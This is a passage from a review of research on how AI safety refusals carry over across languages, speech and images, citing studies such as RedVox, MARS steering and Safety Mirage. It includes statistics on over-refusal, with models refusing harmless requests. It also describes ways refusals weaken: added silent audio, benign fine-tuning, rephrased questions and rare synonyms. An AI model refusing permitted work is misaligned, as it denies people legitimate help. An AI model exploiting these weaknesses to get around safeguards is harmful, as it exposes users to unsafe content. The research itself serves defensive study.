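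To test whether the shared pathways mattered, Miao and colleagues replaced the activity of the units in those pathways with its average level on harmless prompts. In Qwen3-8B, the share of unsafe answers in languages other than English rose from 33% to 92% on one test. Doing the same to an equal number of random pathways changed almost nothing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 31% to 53%. This shows that when these models refuse in other languages, they rely partly on the same units as in English. The evidence is stronger than the comparison of activations in the African languages because Miao and colleagues changed the model and observed the effect.

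Miao and colleagues then trained the models on harmful requests and refusals in English and in translation, and updated only the parameters tied to the safety pathways. These were less than 1% of each model. The table shows unsafe answers on MultiJail, a multilingual test of harmful requests, averaged over languages:

| What they trained | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9% | 28.1% | 31.9% |
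| Random pathways of equal size | 9.6% | 26.9% | 9.0% |
| The whole model | 8.7% | 24.5% | 8.9% |
| A small set of added parameters | 2.5% | 24.9% | 5.9% |
| Safety pathways | 2.5% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Training the safety pathways gave the best or joint-best result in every model, but the choice of pathways clearly mattered only in Qwen, where every other method achieved little. In Llama, training random pathways produced most of the improvement, so much of it probably came from the training data. In Gemma, a standard method that adds a small set of new parameters worked equally well.

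The method also had little effect on general ability. Llama's score on a multilingual mathematics test rose from 40.7% to 40.9% after training, and Qwen's also rose slightly. These results are better than the losses in the MSafeTemp experiments, though the two groups used different mathematics tests and trained on very different amounts of data.

In a final experiment, Miao and colleagues left one language at a time out of Gemma's training data and tested the model in that language. Across five languages, the average rate of unsafe answers on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9%, so the refusals again carried over to languages without any safety examples. The rate fell from 10.2% to 1.9% in Korean but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali, so some languages may still need examples of their own.

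## Refusal of spoken requests

A spoken request may never be converted into text tokens, whereas a translated request still reaches the model as typed text. Some current models refuse harmful spoken requests about as reliably as typed ones, while others refuse them much less often.

### One request in several forms

The RedVox test set compares speech with text, using harmful requests that 52 researchers recorded in their own voices. Savoldi and colleagues started from 350 written requests about crime, weapons, drugs, sexual content and self-harm, and 181 common stereotypes. Participants spoke the harmful part of each request and typed a short follow-up, such as "Any advice on how to do it?" The fully typed versions came with six seconds of silence, ambient noise or babbling voices, or with no audio.

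They tested eight models in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, using the recordings participants had agreed to release. The table shows how each model responded to input that included audio. The last column covers answers in which the model recognised and discouraged the request.

| Model | Unsafe | Controversial | Safe by accident | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 9.9% | 85.8% |
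| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 13.2% | 0.3% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3.4% | 7.5% | 1.3% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 4 (small version) | 5.4% | 12.4% | 2.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.9% | 13.6% | 3.5% | 72.0% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 16.1% | 16.8% | 4.8% | 62.3% |
| Voxtral | 21.9% | 18.4% | 0.8% | 58.9% |

About three-quarters of the prompts behind these rates were typed requests accompanied by silence or noise, not spoken requests. Nearly a third of the prompts concerned stereotypes, which tend to draw controversial answers. The unsafe rates are probably also too low, because the judge model missed 43% of the unsafe answers in a set of 250 that people had labelled, mostly by classifying them as controversial.

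Across the eight models, 5.1% of answers in English were unsafe, compared with 10.0% in the other four languages. For Voxtral, from the French company Mistral, the rate was 14% in English and 28% in French and Spanish. All these languages have plenty of training text, so a shortage of it can't be the reason. Audio also raised the rate of unsafe or controversial answers more in each of the four languages than in English, under at least one condition. However, the overall difference between German and English was not statistically reliable, and the released recordings include only three speakers each for French and Spanish.

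The most useful comparison for studying carryover keeps the language and the harmful content the same. In most open models, unsafe or controversial answers were least common with text alone, more common when irrelevant audio accompanied the same text, and most common when a person spoke the harmful part. Qwen3-Omni was an exception because only one type of irrelevant audio raised its rate of such answers. The closed Gemini models showed no comparable rise.

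Savoldi and colleagues also estimated the average effect across all eight models on the odds of an unsafe or controversial answer, meaning the number of such answers divided by the number of other answers. Irrelevant audio multiplied the odds by about 1.5 to 1.7, and speech multiplied them by 2.6. If a model gave such answers to 10% of typed requests, the rate would rise to roughly 15% with silence or noise and 23% with speech. The odds differed far more between models, with Voxtral's about 29 times those of GPT-realtime-2.

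Developers publish little that would warn users about these differences. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 38 speech models and found that only three reported any safety analysis beyond English. One of the three was Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, which had the second-highest unsafe rate in RedVox.

RedVox never delivers a whole request by speech alone, although voice assistants usually receive requests that way. Splitting the request between speech and text could account for part of the rise from noise to speech. RedVox also contains no harmless requests designed to test over-refusal.

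### Why silence can weaken a refusal

If adding a clip of silence to a harmful typed request makes a model more likely to answer it, refusal must depend partly on what accompanies the text. The model can't have misheard the request or failed to recognise harm in spoken words, because nothing was spoken. Those problems may still contribute to failures with real speech.

Even silent audio adds vectors to the model's input, which can influence the activations that produce its reply. Developers also train audio models largely to transcribe, describe and answer questions about recordings, so the presence of any audio may make the model less likely to refuse.

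In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such a shift in four older open models. They paired 350 harmful typed questions with silence or random noise. Random noise affected all four models, while silence mainly affected the two Qwen models. In Qwen-Audio, the share of questions that drew a harmful answer rose by up to 33 percentage points. Plots of the models' activations also changed when audio was present, and images can shift activations too. Adding audio resembles renewal more closely than translating the request does, because the request stays the same and only its background changes.

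Training a model to accept speech can also weaken its refusals before anyone speaks to it. Yang and colleagues compared the audio models with the text models on which they were based. They asked each question five times and counted it as a failure if any of the five answers was harmful, so these figures are higher than rates for single answers:

| Audio model | Its text model, typed question | Audio model, typed question | Audio model, spoken question |
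|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 21.8% | 44.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 21.8% | 28.5% | 56.7% |
| SALMONN-7B | 80.9% | 63.9% | 67.3% |
| SALMONN-13B | 76.4% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not available | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Qwen-Audio failed on twice as many typed questions as its text model did, and asking the questions aloud raised its failure rate by another 33 points. The SALMONN models came from text models without safety training, so there was little refusal to carry over. Gemini hardly failed. Yang and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained it on several channels from the start. But Gemini also had a separate safety filter, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

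Later training on audio can do similar damage. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes experiments in which three models were trained further on harmless recordings.

The success rate of harmful requests rose from below 10% to as much as 87%. The recordings were selected from larger datasets, so ordinary audio data may do less harm.

### Misunderstanding that passes for safety

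GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest unsafe rate in RedVox, but 9.9% of its answers were safe only because it misunderstood the request. Counting every answer that was not unsafe or controversial as safe would give the model a safety score of almost 96%. Counting only answers in which it recognised and discouraged the request lowers the score to 86%, slightly below those of Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

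If the misunderstood requests are left out, GPT-realtime-2 gave safe answers to 95% of the rest, compared with 89% for Qwen3-Omni. Misunderstanding therefore doesn't fully explain its good result, but we don't know how it would have handled the tenth of requests it misunderstood. If its comprehension improves, it could refuse some of these and give harmful answers to others. About 16% of its answers in German were safe by accident, compared with 8% in English, and it seemed to misunderstand non-native English speakers more often than native ones.

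Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, built a correction for comprehension into their scores. They put 972 harmful requests into 24 combinations of text, speech, images and video. In some versions the whole request was in one channel. In others, a typed instruction referred to a harmful phrase that the model had to hear or see. A judge model decided whether each answer showed that the tested model had understood the request, whether the answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal. Pan and colleagues then calculated both rates from the understood requests only:

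$$h = \frac{\text{understood and answered harmfully}}{\text{understood}}, \qquad f = \frac{\text{understood and refused}}{\text{understood}}$$

They combined these into a safety score between 0 and 1, in which harmful answers weigh more than refusals:

$$\text{safety score} = \frac{(1-h)(1+0.5f)}{1.5}$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of the ten models tested. With speech, pictures or video, and text together, it had a harmful rate of 10.8% and a refusal rate of 64.0%, for a score of 0.79. Most of the others became less safe as the inputs combined more channels. MiniCPM-o 2.6, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 16% of requests on average when they used one channel, 45% when they used two and 59% when they used three.

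Counting only the requests that a model understood prevents misunderstandings from being scored as refusals, but it also leaves each channel with a different set of requests. If a model understands only the simplest spoken requests, its refusal rate on those is not directly comparable with its rate on all the typed ones. Comparing only the requests that the model understood in both channels would avoid this problem.

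### Where spoken refusals hold up

*VoxSafeBench* gives a more favourable picture of recent models. All the open models it tested and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of harmful requests when nobody tried to manipulate them, and refusal rates fell little from text to speech. The spoken requests mostly used synthetic voices.

RedVox and VoxSafeBench conflict less than they seem to, because they test mostly different models. Voxtral and Phi-4-Multimodal, which did worst in RedVox, are not in VoxSafeBench. Qwen3-Omni is in both, and in RedVox irrelevant audio affected it less than any other open model. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* also found that whether spoken or typed prompts produce more toxic answers depends on the model. Phi-4's answers were more toxic when the prompt was spoken, and Qwen2's were more toxic when it was typed, though neither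 difference was large.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants that receive video from a wearable camera. Every model except Qwen2.5-Omni-7B showed better safety understanding when the user's question was typed than when it was spoken in a synthetic voice. The gap was relatively small for the closed models.

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, investigated where refusals of spoken requests originate in five audio models. Removing a refusal-related direction in the middle or later layers of the language model made it much less likely to begin its answer with a refusal. Removing the corresponding direction at the point where audio enters the language model had little effect. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a direction computed only from typed prompts had 99% as much effect on spoken requests as one computed from speech.

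When these models refuse spoken requests, they therefore seem to rely on what the language model learned from text. But their refusal rates for speech varied, from 60% in a small Voxtral model to 100% in Qwen2.5-Omni. Foo and Lee's harmful and harmless prompts also differed in phrasing, which probably made the measured effects larger.

Other kinds of caution carry over less well than refusal. VoxSafeBench includes requests to repeat, format or save credentials such as account numbers. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed them in 24% of cases in text and 78% in clean audio. The open models disclosed most credentials in both channels, so they showed little caution in text that could fail to carry over to audio.

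In another group of tests, the words are harmless and the risk is apparent only from the sound, as when a child asks how to use a power drill. GPT-4o-Audio answered every request in a child's voice as if an adult had asked. Gemini 3 Pro took the child's voice into account in about 40% of cases. When told in writing that the speaker was a child, the best of three text models responded appropriately 92.5% of the time.

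The leading audio models could usually identify such cues when asked directly. The testers also reminded them that the voice and background might matter, without saying which cue was present or what to do about it. This reminder resembles the hint in the fortress experiments, but the models often still didn't answer cautiously. Measuring how much the reminder helped would require a version of the test that omits it.

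### Transcribing first or listening directly

A developer whose model refuses reliably in text can transcribe speech before the model receives it. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen-Audio failed on 77% of spoken questions. Their results suggest that the text model behind it would have failed on about 22% of the same questions if given perfect transcripts. Real transcripts contain errors, so the gain would depend on the speech recogniser.

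Most direct comparisons of the two designs measure general ability instead of refusal. *AzeroS* (2026) describes a model trained to process speech while its language model stayed frozen, so the weights shaped by safety training did not change. On VoiceBench, a test of voice assistants, it scored 72.9, compared with 76.1 for a system that transcribed first and 77.5 for the text model with typed input. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found that Ultravox, a model that processes speech without transcribing it first, behaved almost exactly like a transcribing system built on the same language model, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently. The transcribing systems did better in background noise.

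A closer parallel to refusal is declining to answer a question when the recording doesn't contain the answer. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) tested models that had been told to decline such questions. On synthetic speech, the transcribing system made up answers to 2.5% of unanswerable questions and the direct model to 17.5%. On a second set with different questions and recordings, the rates were 67.7% and 69.8%, too close to show a difference. The transcribing system also declined 11.3% of the answerable questions, compared with 0.7% for the direct model.

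Much of the transcribing system's early advantage came from how easy synthetic speech is to transcribe. Safety tests that use only synthetic voices may therefore overstate how well transcription would work with real users.

Transcription discards the speaker's voice and background sounds, but for now this may reduce safety only slightly, since models that process audio directly often ignore such cues. Developers of such models can instead try to make spoken and typed requests produce similar activations. However, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Curse* that closer alignment between speech and text can carry over weaknesses as well as safeguards.

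### Safety training for speech and its effect on over-refusal

Pan and colleagues also tested whether existing safety datasets would make MiniCPM-o safer with speech. None of the four datasets contained any audio. The table shows harmful answers to requests that the model understood, and its score on OmniBench, a test of general ability:

| Safety examples used in training | Typed requests | Harmful phrase spoken, rest typed | OmniBench |
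|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 15.6% | 49.8% | 44.8% |
| Text (HH-Harmless) | 5.7% | 26.8% | 44.0% |
| Text (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 7.8% | 36.5% | 43.7% |
| Images with text (VLGuard) | 5.6% | 16.9% | 43.7% |
| Images with text (SPA-VL) | 5.7% | 16.9% | 42.6% |

Training on text examples alone made the model considerably safer with speech, and examples with images helped more, although neither kind included spoken requests. This result fits the prediction that training in several contexts carries over better to a new one, but supports it only weakly, because the datasets also differed in content and, in part, in training method.

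Pan and colleagues then converted one text dataset and one image dataset into other forms, including speech. Copies of the model trained in the form used for the test did only slightly better than copies trained on the original data. Adding recordings of existing examples may therefore help less than one would expect from the large gap between text and speech.

*OmniGuard* (2025) reports a similar result for a safety filter, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, images, video and audio. The paper trained the filter several times, leaving out one of the four types of input each time. On audio, the filter's F1 score, which falls when it misses harmful inputs or flags harmless ones, was 65.1% without audio examples and 64.6% with them. The filter was weak on audio in both cases, and adding audio examples did not fix this. Leaving out text examples also made it worse on audio, which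 again suggests that it used what it had learned from text.

The training experiments on MiniCPM-o did not measure over-refusal, so some of the improvement could come from a general reluctance to answer. *SARSteer* (2025) did check helpfulness, but its method steers a model's activations towards refusal while the model answers, without retraining it. It reports that the method improved both safety and helpfulness with each of four refusal prompts.

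Over-refusal of speech is common even without such measures. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) combines speech that sounds harmful with background sounds that make it harmless, such as those of an emergency response. The 12 models tested refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of these clips. People checked a sample of the clips and found 95% of them harmless in context.

Models that over-refused more were not always safer. Qwen2-Audio had the lowest over-refusal rate and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the highest, but judging by the published scores, both refused about 83% of the same speech when no background sound made it harmless. Qwen2-Audio may have understood the scenes better. The added sound may also have weakened its refusals, as silence and noise did in RedVox, in which case its low over-refusal rate would be partly accidental.

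## Refusal when harmful content arrives as an image

A harmful picture, like a spoken request, can reach a language model without becoming text tokens. Vision-language models, which accept images along with text, often answer such pictures when they should refuse. Their activations suggest that many still detect the harm, and researchers have restored some of the missing refusals without further training.

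### Safety inherited from a text model

Vision-language models get most of their safety from the language model inside them, because unsafe images are hard to collect. Attaching a vision encoder can damage that safety. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) measured the safety of Llama 2 Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, as it was trained to handle images. The average rate of unsafe answers rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, and reached 96.2% on tests that included images, even though the training data was safe. The model's other abilities hardly changed.

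Open models newer than Llama 2 also seldom refuse on the basis of a picture alone. When D'Incà and colleagues asked five of them to describe unsafe images, the models refused between 0.2% and 22.9% of the time. Describing a violent picture can be legitimate, so these rates don't measure harm directly. On another test that paired harmful images with unsafe typed instructions, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 gave safe answers more than 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a small version of Gemma 3.

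Commercial models also differ. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) collected 82,256 human ratings of answers from eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. They found large and persistent differences between model families, so some developers have evidently done more than others to make refusals reliable.

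### How an image hides the difference between harmful and harmless

The refusal direction, computed from typed prompts, separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers. In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that adding an image or another non-text input moves the activations along a second direction, which they call drift. Harmful and harmless inputs then lie closer together along the refusal direction, so the model can no longer reliably use that direction to decide what to refuse.

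They found that stronger drift correlated with weaker separation and more harmful answers. To test whether the drift was a cause, they also shifted the activations by a fixed amount against the estimated drift. The separation returned and the models became safer, which is good evidence that the drift causes at least part of the problem. After the correction, the models also recognised harmful inputs again in their later computations. Guo and colleagues used this recovery to decide how much to correct each input.

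*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) proposed that images move activations out of the range in which the language model learned to refuse. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety* (2025) compared several open models and found that those with a larger gap between their image and text embeddings (the vectors that enter the language model) were less safe. The gap appeared when the models first learned to combine images with text, and later fine-tuning did not remove it. Narrowing the gap during that first stage preserved more of the language model's safety.

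### Recovering the hidden signal

D'Incà and colleagues developed a correction called Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS). It uses typed prompts and plain coloured images, and requires no unsafe pictures or retraining.

They began with the refusal direction from typed prompts, scaled to length 1 and written $\hat{d}$. For a new input with activation $h$, they first tried strengthening whatever part of $h$ already lay along that direction:

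$$\bar{h} = h + \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how strongly the direction learned from text is applied. At most layers, applying it made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the direction carries information about images too. But it also caused many needless refusals. At one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4% of safe images.

The reason is that images have a component in common that points towards refusal whatever they show. D'Incà and colleagues estimated this component by giving the model $N$ images of random colours and averaging the activations. They then subtracted the average from the activation for each real image, a step called centring:

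$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i, \qquad h_c = h - \mu$$

A plain coloured image has the effect common to all pictures but no content that could be harmful. Subtracting its effect should therefore leave mostly the effect specific to the real picture.

Suppose again that activations have only two numbers and that the refusal direction is (1, 0), so only the first number matters for refusal. In this invented example, the coloured images average (7, 6):

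| | Harmful image | Harmless image |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (9, 7) | (6, 8) |
| After centring | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Amount along the refusal direction, before centring | 9 | 6 |
| Amount along the refusal direction, after centring | 2 | −1 |

Before centring, both images point strongly towards refusal, and steering would push both further that way. Afterwards only the harmful one does.

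MARS then steers only the inputs that still point towards refusal:

$$s = \max(0,\; h_c \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{r}{\lVert s \rVert + \epsilon}, \qquad \bar{h} = h + \alpha s$$

Here $r$ is the distance from the centred activation to the nearer of two averages, one for refused typed prompts and one for answered ones. It limits the push so that the activation stays in a region where activations from text also fall. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the two averages in the example are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the harmful image's centred activation is 1 unit from the nearer one. MARS therefore moves that image's original activation one unit, from (9, 7) to (10, 7), and leaves the harmless image's activation unchanged.

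The push has length $r$ even when an image points only slightly towards refusal. A harmless image that does so therefore gets the full push, which may explain some of the remaining over-refusal.

Steering every layer damaged the models, so D'Incà and colleagues chose one layer for each model, mainly by how well it separated harmful from harmless typed prompts. They also steered only the first token of the reply, because it largely determines whether a refusal follows. The table shows refusals when the models described images, and scores on MMMU, a test of difficult questions about pictures:

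| Model | Harmless images refused | Unsafe images refused | MMMU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.1% → 1.3% | 18.2% → 43.3% | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2 | 0.1% → 7.3% | 0.2% → 68.1% | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 0.5% → 10.3% | 11.2% → 70.4% | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.1% → 2.2% | 14.2% → 78.5% | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.1% → 0.6% | 22.9% → 51.1% | 50.8 → 38.2 |

Refusals of unsafe images rose in all five models, by between 25 and 68 points. Over-refusal rose much less, though InternVL refused one harmless image in ten, which is a serious drawback for its users. Qwen3.5 looks excellent on the harmless images, but its MMMU score fell by more than 12 points, apparently because it began to refuse ordinary questions. Testing on image descriptions alone would not have revealed this drop.

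Centring was the main reason the refusals stayed selective. Without it, Molmo2 refused 97.1% of unsafe images and 99.2% of harmless ones. The method also carried over to video in some models. Qwen3-VL's refusals of harmful videos rose from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL's rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%.

These results suggest that the safety signal is present in the models but obscured. The evidence is stronger than it was for Bashkir and Tajik, where adding the English refusal direction pushed the model towards refusing everything. MARS pushes an image's activation towards refusal only if it already points that way, so the model must represent some difference between unsafe and harmless pictures for MARS to be this selective. The model may still not fully understand harm, and a model whose language component never learned to refuse would have no signal to recover.

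Studies disagree about which way images shift activations. D'Incà and colleagues found a shift towards refusal, but *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) reports a shift towards the "safer" side, which would directly explain why models underestimate harm. The two studies may have measured different directions, or the sign may depend on the model and layer. In any case, a shift towards refusal along $\hat{d}$ can't be enough to trigger a refusal, since the unsteered Gemma 3 refused almost no harmless images.

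### A written warning does less for images

If the signal is there, a reminder might bring it out. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this on LLaVA-CoT, which writes out its reasoning before answering. They gave it the same harmful instructions as typed text or inside an image, with and without a short warning that the content was harmful and the model should refuse.

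| Where the harmful instruction appeared | Unsafe answers without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 55.6% | 0.0% |
| Inside an image | 70.1% | 51.5% |

The warning is much more explicit than the hint in the fortress experiments, yet the model still answered about half of the image requests unsafely. The comparison with text-only requests is imperfect because LLaVA-CoT does not use its usual reasoning mode when there is no image. Still, a gap this wide makes it unlikely that the model only needed a prompt to think about safety. A text warning may do little to correct activations that the image has shifted.

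Safety prompts can also make models refuse harmless requests. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), one such prompt made Qwen3-VL refuse 40.3% of harmless requests on one test but barely affected another model, VisionReasoner.

### Training in one channel and testing in the other

Steering changes a model only while it runs. Training changes the weights, and Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested whether its effects pass between text and images. They used unlearning, which trains a model out of producing particular answers. Their version minimises a sum of three terms:

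$$L = -0.5\,L_{\text{harmful}} + L_{\text{refusal}} + D$$

$L_{\text{harmful}}$ measures how badly the model predicts a harmful answer, and its minus sign means that training makes that answer less likely. $L_{\text{refusal}}$ measures how badly the model predicts a fixed refusal, which training makes more likely, so the method includes refusal training despite its name. $D$ penalises changes in how the model handles ordinary inputs.

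Balaji and colleagues applied it to three older open models that each take in images differently. LLaVA-1.5 converts a picture into vectors and places them beside the text tokens. InstructBLIP first compresses the picture into 32 vectors. IDEFICS feeds image information into the language model through extra layers at many depths.

After training on harmful text, all three models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 0.5% of harmful images (0.4% for LLaVA). Training on harmful images carried over less well to text. For typed requests, the next table shows first the share of answers that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, marked as unsafe, and then the share that contained no stock refusal phrase.

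| Model | Before training | After training on images | After targeted training on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.1% / 73.6% | 13.9% / 40.3% | 1.4% / 43.1% |
| IDEFICS | 31.9% / 100% | 9.7% / 31.9% | 0.0% / 27.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 15.3% / 95.2% | 2.8% / 3.1% | 0.0% / 5.9% |

Balaji and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to how closely each design ties images to text, not to which parts of the models were trained, since they changed only the language model in both directions. Every answer comes from the language model, so refusals learned from text can affect image requests too. But in LLaVA, where image vectors sit beside the words, the language model can learn to treat inputs that contain a picture separately. A refusal learned from such inputs may depend on the picture, much as extinguished fear stays low only in the place where extinction happened. InstructBLIP's small set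 of 32 image vectors seems to make the two channels share more processing.

That explanation fits the results, but it rests on three models that also differ in other ways, such as their vision encoders. The image and typed tests were also unequal. The harmful images contained written requests, so their content was close to the text training. The 72 typed requests ranged from blunt questions to academic and fictional ones, and a model could reasonably answer some of them.

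Another experiment gives firmer evidence that the language model matters most. When Balaji and colleagues trained only the vision encoder, or only the part that connects it to the language model, the effect did not carry over to text at all.

Their targeted method, CrossInf, selects which parts of the language model to train. It divides the model into blocks, each consisting of one component in one layer, and uses a small set of typed requests to estimate how strongly training each block on images would affect the model's behaviour on text. It then trains only the most influential blocks, which make up half of all blocks in LLaVA and 30% in the other two models. This resembles training shared safety pathways across languages. The method uses the typed requests only to choose the blocks, but someone still has to write them.

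In LLaVA, CrossInf cut unsafe answers from 13.9% to 1.4%, or from ten answers to one. The share of answers without a refusal phrase rose slightly, because many of LLaVA's replies were repetitive or incoherent, and so neither harmful nor refusals. Llama Guard missed about half of the answers that human raters considered unsafe, and 74% of such answers from models that had undergone unlearning. The true rates of unsafe answers are therefore probably higher than the first figures in the table, though IDEFICS improved on both measures. Ordinary unlearning gave only shallow protection, since much of the harmful behaviour returned when the same content appeared in a different visual form.

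### Mixing text and image examples

If safety training on text carries over to images so well, developers might not need to train on harmful images at all. In *Words Before Pixels*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by preparing the same training examples in three forms: the original image with its question, a written description of the image with the question, and the image with only a generic prompt. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on different mixtures of these, again by unlearning, and tested it on new examples. They counted any refusal or irrelevant response to a harmful request as a success, so some successes may be safe by accident.

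| Training examples | Total | Harmful requests refused or evaded | Harmless requests refused or evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28.7% | 10.6% |
| 341 images with a generic prompt | 341 | 35.5% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 image-question pairs | 1,000 | 35.3% | 15.9% |
| 1,000 written versions | 1,000 | 58.8% | 26.0% |
| 500 pairs and 500 written versions | 1,000 | 46.6% | 16.8% |
| 500 pairs and 1,000 written versions | 1,500 | 97.5% | 35.1% |

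The model learned more from written versions than from the original pairs, which is consistent with what Balaji and colleagues found. The benefit of mixing is less clear, because the best mixture had 1,500 examples and the single-form sets had at most 1,000. When trained on a mixture of 1,000 examples, the model did worse on harmful requests than when trained on written versions alone, but it also refused fewer harmless requests.

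A second experiment offers better evidence that varied training examples help. Yao and colleagues trained LLaVA to rate how harmful COVID memes were, then tried to make it unlearn the ratings for some of them. After training on 250 unlearning examples in a single form, the model still rated 71% to 81% of those memes correctly. A mixture of only 200 examples reduced this to 22.7%, though the model also became less accurate on memes it should still have rated correctly. Rating memes is very different from refusing requests, however. Neither experiment tests the prediction about several contexts, because that prediction concerns a channel left out of training.

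Yao and colleagues also found that it matters which examples a developer converts into text. Their method, ModRoute, calculates how sensitive the training loss $\ell$ is to each of the $n$ numbers that make up an image:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_k}\right|$$

Here $v_k$ is one of those numbers. A high $G$ means that training on the picture would put heavy pressure on the model's visual processing, so ModRoute replaces those examples with written versions and keeps the rest as pairs. With half the examples converted, LLaVA refused or evaded 97.6% of harmful requests and 30.5% of harmless ones. Its combined score for safety and usefulness was 0.847, compared with 0.581 when Yao and colleagues chose the half at random. Random choice did nearly as well (0.826) when they converted three-quarters of the examples. Such a large difference between neighbouring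 mixtures is a reason to be cautious about the result from any single mixture.

Text training may also look more effective than it is because of how tests are written. *VLSBench* (2024) found that in many image safety tests, the typed question describes what is dangerous in the picture, so a model can refuse based on the words without understanding the image. On a new test whose questions don't reveal the danger, models trained on text alone did worse than models trained on images and text together. So text training probably covers harms revealed by the wording of a request, while harms visible only in the picture probably need image examples.

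### A refusal attached to a word

Some newer models produce images as well as read them, and their refusals can fail even when the request is typed. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) studied models that can draw something accurately but cannot describe it. When ChatGPT-5 drew nine famous film posters from memory, its pictures violated about 6% of the requirements for an accurate copy, compared with 45% for its written descriptions of the same posters.

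The researchers then explored what this could mean for safety, using pictures of feet as a stand-in for harmful content. They first trained Janus-Pro, an open model, to draw feet when a prompt mentioned "secondary balance units", a rare expression. They then trained it to refuse requests for pictures of feet, including misspelled ones, while agreeing to harmless requests. They repeated the whole process three times.

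On average, the models refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word and 24% of those that used the rare expression. They never refused the harmless requests. The rates varied a lot between runs, but the models always refused less often when the request used the rare expression. They could still draw feet, so the training had taught them when to refuse without removing the ability.

Both kinds of request were typed, so this isn't a failure to carry over between input channels in the usual sense. The refusal depended on the wording, and the two expressions were linked mainly through the pictures they produced. But any model might fail on a synonym that its safety training omitted. Comparing this model with one that had learned the rare expression from written definitions would show how much of the failure comes from the divide between words and pictures.

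### Superficial cues and over-refusal

Training on harmful images can help where text training doesn't carry over, but a model can learn from it to judge a question by its wording instead of its content. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, examined VLGuard, a widely used set of images with questions, and found that harmful and harmless questions tended to use different wording for reasons unrelated to their content. One phrasing appeared in more than 80% of the harmless questions.

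Training on this data seemed very successful at first. LLaVA's unsafe answers to harmful requests fell from 64.3% to 0.2%, and it refused only 4.5% of harmless requests. But when Chen and colleagues gave harmless questions the phrasing typical of harmful ones, the model refused 91.8% of them. Rephrasing harmful questions to resemble harmless ones brought back many unsafe answers. Much of the model's apparent caution about images was therefore a response to the phrasing of the questions.

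This complicates measuring carryover, because a model trained and tested on the same style of question can appear to refuse harmful images reliably when it has learned little about them. Chen and colleagues found that unlearning, which they did without using refusals as training targets, depended much less on wording. With one such method, LLaVA refused only 7.6% of the reworded harmless requests. However, about 94% of its replies to the original harmful requests were irrelevant, so it had mostly learned to evade them rather than explain that it would not help.

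Over-refusal also appears without any deliberate change in wording. Yousaf and colleagues tested LLaVA-CoT on harmless inputs that look sensitive in isolation, such as "Shoot!!" with a photograph of a basketball game. The table shows averages over two tests of harmful requests and two of harmless ones:

| Safety training | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 30.7% |
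| VLGuard | 0.5% | 93.2% |
| Reasoning written by a stronger model | 2.8% | 71.7% |
| Reasoning written by LLaVA-CoT itself, with guidance | 1.7% | 55.9% |

The average score on standard tests of image understanding fell by only about one point after VLGuard training, so these tests hardly revealed this side effect. Yousaf and colleagues suggest that a model trained on another model's examples picks up that model's threshold for refusing as well as its caution. In their alternative, LLaVA-CoT writes its own examples, with guidance first to identify the harm as it reasons and then to choose a safe reply. Guiding only the reasoning left 29.9% of answers unsafe, so recognising harm in an image did not reliably lead this model to refuse.

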